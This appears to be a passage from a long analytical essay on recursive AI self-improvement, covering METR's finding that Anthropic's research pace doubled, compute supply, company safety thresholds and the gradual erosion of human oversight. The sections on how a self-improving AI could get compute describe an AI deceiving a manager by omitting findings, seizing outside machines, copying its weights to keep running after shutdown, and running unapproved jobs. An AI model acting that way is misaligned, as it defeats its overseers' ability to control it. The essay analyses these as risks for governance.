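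METR had data on what Anthropic spent on running agents, and it says it may have underrated causes other than AI. But its public findings don't show how much of the gain came from better agents and how much from more chips to run them on. This matters for whether compute limits growth, because a gain from models that do more with each chip might continue with a fixed number of chips, while a gain from running many more agents would level off once chip purchases stopped.

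The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The leading score on the ordinary Epoch index, nostalgebraist points out, also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The faster rise came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores show a single bend of about the same size, a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 bend to AI agents, because agents were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist questions whether the 2025 bend reflects anything more than Anthropic adopting the same training method later.

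METR partly allows for this. It accepts that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025 but claims that AI sustains the faster pace now. Yet OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their faster rate after 2024, which suggests that a new training method can support a doubled pace for a long time. METR had separate figures for initial training and reinforcement learning, so it could have tested nostalgebraist's explanation, but the public version does not include any findings on it.

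The same objection casts doubt on the baseline. If Anthropic was slow to adopt reasoning training, its progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, and a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR lists this among the ways it may have overestimated the change. Anthropic would still be moving twice as fast as before, but the doubling would be weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, the kind at which AI improves fastest. For this reason, METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it is less sure about broader, vaguer ones. It adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

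Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the error is large and in one direction. He uses records from OpenAI and Google of how AI performs in their everyday work. At OpenAI, the length of task that models finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, which has not released it. His figures are more relevant to what a higher score means for real research than to METR's account of what caused the speed-up, because METR's interviewees said it came mainly from AI assisting people, not working alone.

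### Is compute about to run short?

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment.

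This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a shortage of compute is holding back a leading developer, and it suggests that a shortage need not do so in the near term. But Anthropic keeps adding chips, and a developer whose supply grows fast enough will not notice a shortage. METR would have needed to observe Anthropic's research for some time without new chips to learn whether AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of them.

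The finding also doesn't show whether people could stop the process. They probably could have in October 2026, because most of the acceleration still depended on researchers who chose what to ask of their agents and what to do with the results. McCandlish, describing METR's conclusions, says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

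### Why twice as fast may not become four times as fast

A doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing throughout, so METR's figures measure the combined effect of AI and those inputs.

For example, suppose that hiring and chip purchases triple a developer's research effort each year. In the Jones model, with a return to research of 1 and no crowding, algorithmic efficiency then also triples each year. If the developer uses AI to double the pace of progress, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year, it needs twice the research effort at the start. That effort must then grow ninefold each year, because the developer is using up ideas faster. Staff and chips still provide only a threefold rise, so the amount by which AI multiplies their work must also triple each year, from 2 at the start to 6 after a year.

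If the developer then stopped hiring and buying chips while AI's multiplier kept tripling each year, research effort would grow only threefold a year, and progress would gradually fall back to its old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research for a while, and its contribution would have grown every month, but the process would still have depended on outside inputs. To sustain the faster pace without those inputs, AI's multiplier would have to grow ninefold a year. METR has not published a measurement of the multiplier's growth.

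Cotra's reading is more alarming. If Anthropic needs AI to contribute more and more just to keep its present pace, and has kept it for months, then AI's contribution must have been growing quickly. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This depends on METR being right that AI sustains the pace, and on the growth continuing, for which a single bend in a graph is weak evidence. The scores fit two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, while compounding acceleration would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. If the public scores showed a second bend that no new training method or burst of spending could explain, Cotra's extrapolation would be much harder to dismiss.

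### The developers' own measures

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work while people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so part of the increase could come from the models judging Claude's role differently from how people would.

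Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. That assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was, which seems unlikely if staff began with the easiest tasks. If the 26% already handed over took people no time and they spent the time saved on the other 74%, they would get through only about 1.35 times as much work. The rest of any doubling would have to come from AI helping with tasks that people still lead, which is what METR's interviewees described.

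OpenAI announced in September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a news site, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for such intervention, so a system that meets it may still be far from able to work unsupervised for days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

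Coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. It might have gone from 0.01% to 1%, which would leave nearly all the compute for other uses, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean that OpenAI had reorganised its research around agents. The figure measures only the compute given to agents, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI gained from them. It does show that managers deliberately moved chips towards AI research labour, and they could presumably move them back.

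### Good engineering, rejected papers

Company measures mostly count tasks, code and time saved. Kirgis and co-authors tested something closer to complete research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the two resulting papers and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

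Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge others' answers to their own questions harshly. Anthropic has also trained several stronger models since, so the result is weak evidence of what its best internal system can do. Still, it suggests that in mid-2026 the ability to build and run experiments was not enough to produce research that experts would accept. An agent working with a researcher needs less judgement about which questions to pursue, because the researcher can discard a poor question early. While developers' agents still depend on people for this judgement, their research will slow down if those people stop providing it.

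## Could a self-improving AI get more compute than people chose to give it?

Even if a developer refuses to buy more chips, its existing cluster can do more AI research over time. Better software gets more work out of each chip, and a cluster that has finished training a model can start running it. Revenue from AI makes it easier to approve buying more chips, and AI could also help design and build them. An AI might influence the people who allocate chips, or use machines without permission. These routes differ in how long they take and whether they need human approval.

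### More work from the same chips

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Part of this drop in price probably comes from faster chips and thinner profit margins, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain less. Tadepalli estimates a much smaller gain in efficiency, 2.5-fold a year.

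Speculative decoding is one example of a software gain. A large model normally produces its answer one token at a time. With this method, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and keeps those that match what it would have produced. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the same chips then produce 1.6 to 2 times as much output.

An engineer might install such a change within days, with only the usual code approvals. Improvements to training help only after a new training run.

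Refusing new chips would not stop the agents' total output from growing as their software became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every four months, managers would have to halve the agents' chips every four months to keep output the same. They could instead require approval for any software change that lets more agents run, but a company would normally welcome such a change.

### After a training run ends

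Developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI notes that each running instance needs only a few dozen. When a training run ends, it frees enough chips to run many copies of the model, so the developer has created its own hardware overhang.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, so its cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use, while training takes about six because the cluster must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. If the cluster used its chips equally well for both tasks, it could run the finished model at three times the training rate, or about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

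The size of the model doesn't affect the answer, because a model twice as large needs twice the compute both to train on the same tokens and to run.

It's hard to say how many people 200,000 copies would equal, because estimates of how many tokens match a person's workday differ widely. Each copy would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make one copy equal to about 18 people. On a set of software tasks, though, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day. At those rates, the 200,000 copies would do the work of about 100,000 to 1.1 million people, and only on tasks the model can do.

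In practice the cluster would support fewer copies, mainly because its chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights and stored data about the text so far. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each copy needs the data for its own text. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve only 5–30% of their top speed when running a model. If the cluster reached 40% of its top speed in training and 10% when running the model, it would support 50,000 copies instead of 200,000.

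Research agents need especially large amounts of compute because they read long files and keep long records of their work. Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce running a large open model. The estimates ranged from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, and were lower when the model had to read more text for each reply. Models that reason for longer before they answer also use more compute per task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that this reduces the number of copies a developer can run at once.

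The copies would also take chips away from other research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that a cluster filled with AI researchers can't also train their successor or run their experiments. It argues that if their ideas are no better than those of the best people, "it makes sense to run zero copies". Zero seems too low, since agents also write code and can stop failing experiments early, but some of the cluster would have to be kept for training and experiments.

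Greater efficiency would ease this conflict. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The copies would use 6% of the company's compute, and experiments would use 35%. These figures assume large efficiency gains beforehand.

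A developer could quickly switch a cluster from training an AI to running copies of it, perhaps in days. But someone would have to decide to do this, because the developer also needs those chips to serve customers and train its next model. Executives could insist on safety tests first.

### Buying chips with what AI earns

More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this an economic feedback loop and says it is plainly already operating within individual companies.

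The loop accelerates by itself only if doubling the chip stock more than doubles revenue. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and earns enough to buy another 50,000 each year, so its number of chips is growing by 50% a year. Suppose also that chip prices and the share of revenue it spends on chips stay the same. If revenue has risen 2.5-fold by the time the company has 200,000 chips, it can buy 125,000 a year, and its growth rate rises to 62.5%. If revenue has risen only 1.6-fold, it can buy 80,000 a year, and the rate falls to 40%.

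AI companies' budgets currently depend more on outside investment than on revenue. Investors who expect a takeoff can therefore pay for chips years before AI earns enough to cover the cost, but the purchases could stop suddenly if those investors lost confidence.

A company can rent existing chips within months, but a new data centre takes years to build. Investors, cloud companies, chip makers and local authorities all have to agree. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. But each cancellation concerned a particular site, and a developer can look for another.

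Cloud companies may have more power to refuse a developer compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If several of them refused to supply a developer, it would have trouble replacing them. But they make money by selling compute, and some develop leading models themselves.

### What suppliers can deliver

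Money can't increase the supply of chips quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer whose budget grows faster than that has to take chips from other buyers or pay more for them. It has some room to do so, because leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

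Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, has nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has finished building its second factory in Arizona but won't begin high-volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. Elon Musk aims to start volume production at his proposed Terafab plant in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledges that the date is very uncertain. But TSMC expects its capacity for its latest generation of chips to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

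Memory may be scarcer. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take so long to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026). But the company benefits when investors believe this, and others expect the shortage to end sooner. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worries about oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. A glut would make it cheaper for a self-improving AI's owners to expand its compute.

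A memory shortage slows the growth of compute, but it doesn't necessarily give people more chances to refuse an AI more compute, because it also leads buyers to commit earlier. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has already signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. The buyers made those commitments before anyone could test the models that the memory will serve.

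Electricity is a constraint too, though supply has been growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so each watt supports roughly 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, probably within a decade.

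### Better chips, then more factories

AI could also increase the supply of compute directly, by designing better chips and later by running the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for building AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and chipmaking equipment. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and eventually mine the raw materials.

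| Loop | Main delay | Who has to cooperate | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Much of industry, including mining, construction and energy | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

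Forethought calls these figures very rough, and its probabilities leave out regulation and conflict. They describe the loops after AI has taken over all the relevant work.

The chip-technology loop scores higher than the software loop because hardware research has been so productive. In the past, each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of computing per dollar. Some of that effort was physical work, so the return to thinking alone is lower, but Forethought still expects it to be above 1. So the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, which would give people more time to react if software improvements faded.

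That time could be shorter than it looks from the table. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a large burst of software progress produces an AI that finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories. Even now, some hardware gains don't need a new factory. Chip makers can often start producing a new design right away, whereas a better lithography machine, which prints the patterns on chips, must first be built and installed.

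AI companies can't complete either hardware loop by themselves. Chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves AI developers with less training data, and not every idea can be tested on a computer. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold important parts of the supply chain. The governments of those countries could interrupt production, and so could other governments that control materials. According to Observer, TSMC has begun to look for equipment that uses fewer rare earths in case Chinese export restrictions disrupt its supplies.

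A refusal would matter less if another country were willing to go ahead. Forethought expects fast industrial growth to favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, and names China and the Gulf states. People would still own the land, mines and power stations, but no single owner could stop the growth.

### An AI that advises on allocation, or decides it

An AI could get more compute without deceiving anyone, because a sensible research manager will give more to its proposals if they produce better results than other projects. AI research advice is already improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. A manager who saw such results might reasonably start following the model's recommendations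 about which experiments to run.

Deception would make the manager's consent much less meaningful, because an AI that wrote the report could leave out the finding that would have led the manager to refuse. Independent tests would help, as long as the AI didn't run them.

The manager might eventually let the AI allocate the chips itself. The AI would probably do this faster than a committee and could reassign idle chips at night. People would then set the rules and limits but make few of the individual decisions.

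Suppose research agents start with 5% of a developer's chips, and an automated system can raise a successful project's share by a tenth of its current size each week. After 25 weeks the agents could have 54% of the chips without anyone having decided to give them that much, and no weekly increase would have exceeded five percentage points.

A single reallocation could take minutes by this route, and a large shift could take months. Someone has to consent only once, when they hand the agents the task of allocating compute. That person could also set a fixed cap on the agents' share, or take the task back. Taking it back becomes harder if the staff who used to do it have left, or if research slows down whenever someone tries.

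### Machines that belong to someone else

An AI could also use machines without their owners' permission. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But breaking into a computer wouldn't give an AI nearly enough chips to train a leading model.

Of the training runs whose size Epoch AI lists, the largest was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training. An AI that had seized control of 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to repeat the run. To repeat it in 100 days, the AI would need about 145,000, and their owners would almost certainly notice they were missing.

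Scattered machines are also harder to use together. During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. The weights of the large open model that Epoch AI used for its calculations take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Sending that much over a connection of one gigabit a second takes more than an hour, so 10,000 such exchanges would take about 15 months. Compressing the updates or sending them less often could greatly reduce this time. Distance may therefore not rule out scattered training, but the AI would still have to find enough chips.

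Running copies of a model is much easier than training one. A thousand chips could run a couple of dozen instances of a large model, each working on many tasks at once, and the instances would have little need to communicate. An AI that had copied its own weights to those chips could use the instances to earn money, look for better algorithms, or keep working after its developer had switched it off. It could use the money to rent more chips from a company that didn't know who its customer was. But it would probably still need a large cluster to turn a better algorithm into a leading model.

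The developer's own cluster is the most likely place for a self-improving AI to get extra compute. It already has the chips, the fast connections and the model's weights, and the AI agents have permission to run jobs on it. Unapproved jobs that used 5% of a 700,000-chip cluster would be running on 35,000 chips. The developer could prevent this by checking what each job does as well as who submitted it, but that would become harder as agents submitted more jobs.

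### How much growth a refusal would stop

If people refused every request for chips, growth would slow but probably not stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly rise in the compute available to run models, and concludes that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. On these figures, a freeze on new chips would still leave tenfold growth. With Tadepalli's lower estimate for efficiency, the freeze would cut growth from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. Efficiency might also improve more slowly without new chips.

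Efficiency gains and unauthorised use are the only routes that don't need fresh consent. Efficiency matters more for now, because it works on the world's best clusters and doesn't require anyone to break a rule. Turning a training cluster over to copies of the AI, or letting an AI allocate chips, does need someone's agreement, but a busy manager could easily treat either as routine. Buying chips and building factories need agreement from many more people, most of whom would be deciding about profits, jobs or a building site, not takeoff.

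## Which human decisions come before takeoff, and would they be recognised in time?

Before AI systems can take over building their successors, people have to agree to at least seven steps. The expensive steps come early, before those systems exist. Some of the later ones cost almost nothing, and a developer could take them without holding a meeting to decide.

### Seven decisions

The order below is the usual one, though the steps overlap in practice.

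| Decision | Who usually decides | What they know | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and build a data centre | Investors, cloud companies, the developer's board | Forecasts of demand, and results from models that will be out of date when it opens | Only at great cost, though owners can put the chips to other uses |
| Start a large training run | Senior management | Small-scale tests and the record of the last model | Yes, on any day, if they write off the compute already spent |
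| Use the new model internally | Executives, advised by safety teams | The first tests of the finished model | They can withdraw access, but the model's contributions remain |
| Give research agents more compute | Research managers, or software they have set up | Results of the agents' earlier projects | Within minutes, if they accept slower research |
| Let agents choose experiments without review | Team leaders | How often reviewers have had to overrule the agents | Yes, while staff still understand the work |
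| Let agents train a successor | Senior management for a large run, perhaps nobody for a small one | Mostly the agents' own plans and reports | They can delete the successor, at least until it is in use |
| Release the model | Executives | The fullest tests, and often months of internal use | They can close a hosted service but can't recall published weights |

Anthropic has already made the first decision by committing to buy compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. A worrying test result in 2027 would probably come too late to affect most of the orders. Executives who wanted to stop would have to leave the chips idle or use them for something else.

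A training run is much easier to undo. If a run costs $1 billion over 100 days and management stops it on day 20, the company loses $200 million and can reassign the chips the same week. But managers seldom have a safety reason to stop at that point, because a partly trained model may reveal little about what the finished model can do.

Whether to use a model internally is the first decision people can make with test results from the model itself, and approval lets the model start speeding up research. Companies can refuse this step, since Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one leading model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

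The three decisions about research agents are easier to miss. Training a successor on tens of thousands of chips would be a matter for the board. But an agent with a standing allowance might train the existing model further on a few hundred chips without any executive approving it, and the result could be a better researcher than the model that made it.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders largely control the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary shareholder control. He thinks the core business plan is "closing the loop" of self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, the people who could refuse to go ahead have told investors that the business depends on it. They could still change their minds, but that would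 presumably take strong evidence.

### Why a release decision can come too late

Outsiders usually learn about a model when its developer releases it. By then it may have spent months helping to build the next one.

Anthropic's Model 2 finished training in July 2026. The company disclosed it in a risk report on 14 August and had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model like this can affect its successors without anyone deciding whether to release it. The Indian Express puts the end of Model 3's training in August to September, and Model 4's in September to October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* explains that METR's timeline of the company's unreleased models used the date each became available to most staff (Brinsa, 2026). That date is a much better guide than a launch date to when a model could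 begin to influence research.

Suppose a developer starts using a model in July, and a committee meets in October to decide whether to release it. At the pace of Models 2 to 4, the developer will have trained two more models by then. If the committee refuses, customers don't get the July model, but the developer still has both successors and any code or ideas the July model contributed to them. The refusal might speed up research for a while, because the chips reserved for customers could be used for research instead.

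Release decisions still matter for other dangers, such as customers using a model to break into computers. But a government that required tests only before release would give the developer of a self-improving AI no reason to stop earlier.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down levels of AI-driven research at which they intend to act. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes in some detail.

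Anthropic meets its threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what two years would have brought before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

For example, suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, and now gain 20. The developer would meet the pace condition if AI agents had plausibly done much of the extra work and further acceleration seemed likely. It would not meet the condition if it had simply hired three times as many people, and using AI to make each researcher twice as productive would not be enough either.

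Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch staff and AI systems for suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models share its aims, and reports that outsiders review. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the aim as making the AI harder to steal and monitoring everything in its development. None of these measures stops the research. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

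The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its levels for self-improvement much further apart. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to stronger security at High, and to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

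So OpenAI promised the stronger response but set a higher threshold for it. A developer moving at twice its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, would be well short of a fivefold speed-up. And if the fivefold pace had to last three months before anyone could confirm it, the developer would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its definition by calling the measure of pace a lagging indicator and the superhuman researcher a leading one. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

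### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

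Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that promising to stop alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account of the revision, accepts his reasoning and finds its soundness more troubling than bad faith would have been. If competition makes even a sincere pledge too hard to keep, other companies are unlikely to keep theirs either.

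The revision removed a refusal that Anthropic had committed to in advance. Its executives can still stop a training run or withhold a model, but they now have to make the case each time, when the drawbacks of stopping are obvious and the danger is uncertain. Since Anthropic could drop the pledge by revising its own document, it might also have done so on the day the pledge first applied. The loss is therefore smaller than it seems, though outsiders can no longer point to a broken promise if the company carries on.

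### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

During 2026, Anthropic and METR had trouble agreeing whether the company had reached its threshold, even with the same data in front of them.

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed about the models of that time but found the evidence inadequate. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative.

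In the August report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before. Models had become so good at its best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer show how much better one model was than another, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic therefore relied more on estimates of the overall pace of progress, which were very close to the threshold. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

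Using one of the private report's leading indicators, METR calculated that the factor was 1.97. At that rate, a year's progress falls short of a full doubling by only 11 days of progress at the old pace. No available measure is nearly precise enough to detect that difference. Brinsa reports that METR's own estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

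METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. But Cotra, considering the evidence for October, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

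Part of the difficulty is the choice of baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the present pace both with the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI and with what it would expect now without that help. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI. It would then be going twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. The same data could meet one comparison and miss the other. (This assumes that the contributions simply add up, which is a simplification.)

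In the original prospectus for its share offering, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company had not yet designated any current model as over the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a second amendment that it had met the definition.

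Zinner's newsletter, which credits a bot as co-author, is a secondary source for that last filing, but it quotes the determination directly. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the pace condition applies to the company's research as a whole, and the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects but has not yet seen.

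This rule is sensible because benchmark scores for a new model reflect research that staff finished months earlier, so a company that waited for them would always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. METR had access to forecasts for future models but could not publish them, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

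McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic's promised analysis would cover where the company stood against its policy, as well as new steps on safety and security (statement in ETV Bharat). Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus where it stood, without the analysis, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

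One reason to take the determination seriously is that a company has to be careful about what it tells investors. But companies also use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, so warnings about what "may" happen are weaker evidence than a statement that it has. Anthropic crossed the threshold through thousands of ordinary research decisions, without anyone having to approve the crossing, and people argued afterwards about the date.

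### Small steps or a handover?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has given reasons both to expect a clear moment of choice and to doubt that there will be one. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he argued that AI research was unlikely to be automated in a single recognisable event, that in an important sense its automation was already happening, and that almost all of it would take place out of public view. He thought outsiders might not notice even a large acceleration, because AI was already improving faster than most of them could follow.

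After METR's assessment, Ball wrote again in Hyperdimensional and distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths produce iron and railways carried material for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He saw ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspected that people still did most of the specifying.

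He opposes banning weak recursion, partly because developers need AI to monitor AI agents and do safety research. But he thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, and he would support laws to prevent it. Anthropic has taken a similar position, telling investors that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this became technically possible. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company was also considering a policy change to keep people in charge.

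Ball's two positions are consistent if automation is gradual but control passes from people to AI at a definite point. A company could let AI write all its code and run all its experiments, but still decide for itself whether to train the next model.

Ball wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but they can lose actual control gradually, without a rule change to mark when it happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They point out that automation could weaken both. Researchers who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, and agents may produce more work than anyone can check.

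Suppose AI agents run 100 experiments a week and a team reviews all of them. The agents' output doubles every two months, while the team stays the same size. After a year the agents run 6,400 experiments a week and people review fewer than 2% of them, although no one decided to leave the rest unreviewed. The manager who signs off the next training run still has full authority to refuse it, but may have no independent grounds for refusing.

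Chan, Padarath and colleagues also list ways automation could help. Agents leave extensive records of their work, which people can inspect more easily than another person's thoughts, and AI tools can do some of the inspecting. Staff could also spend the time they save on routine work on oversight, if their employer wanted them to. So the 2% isn't inevitable. If a second AI system screened all 6,400 experiments and sent the team the 100 most worrying, people might understand the work better than they did at the start, as long as they had good reason to trust the screening.

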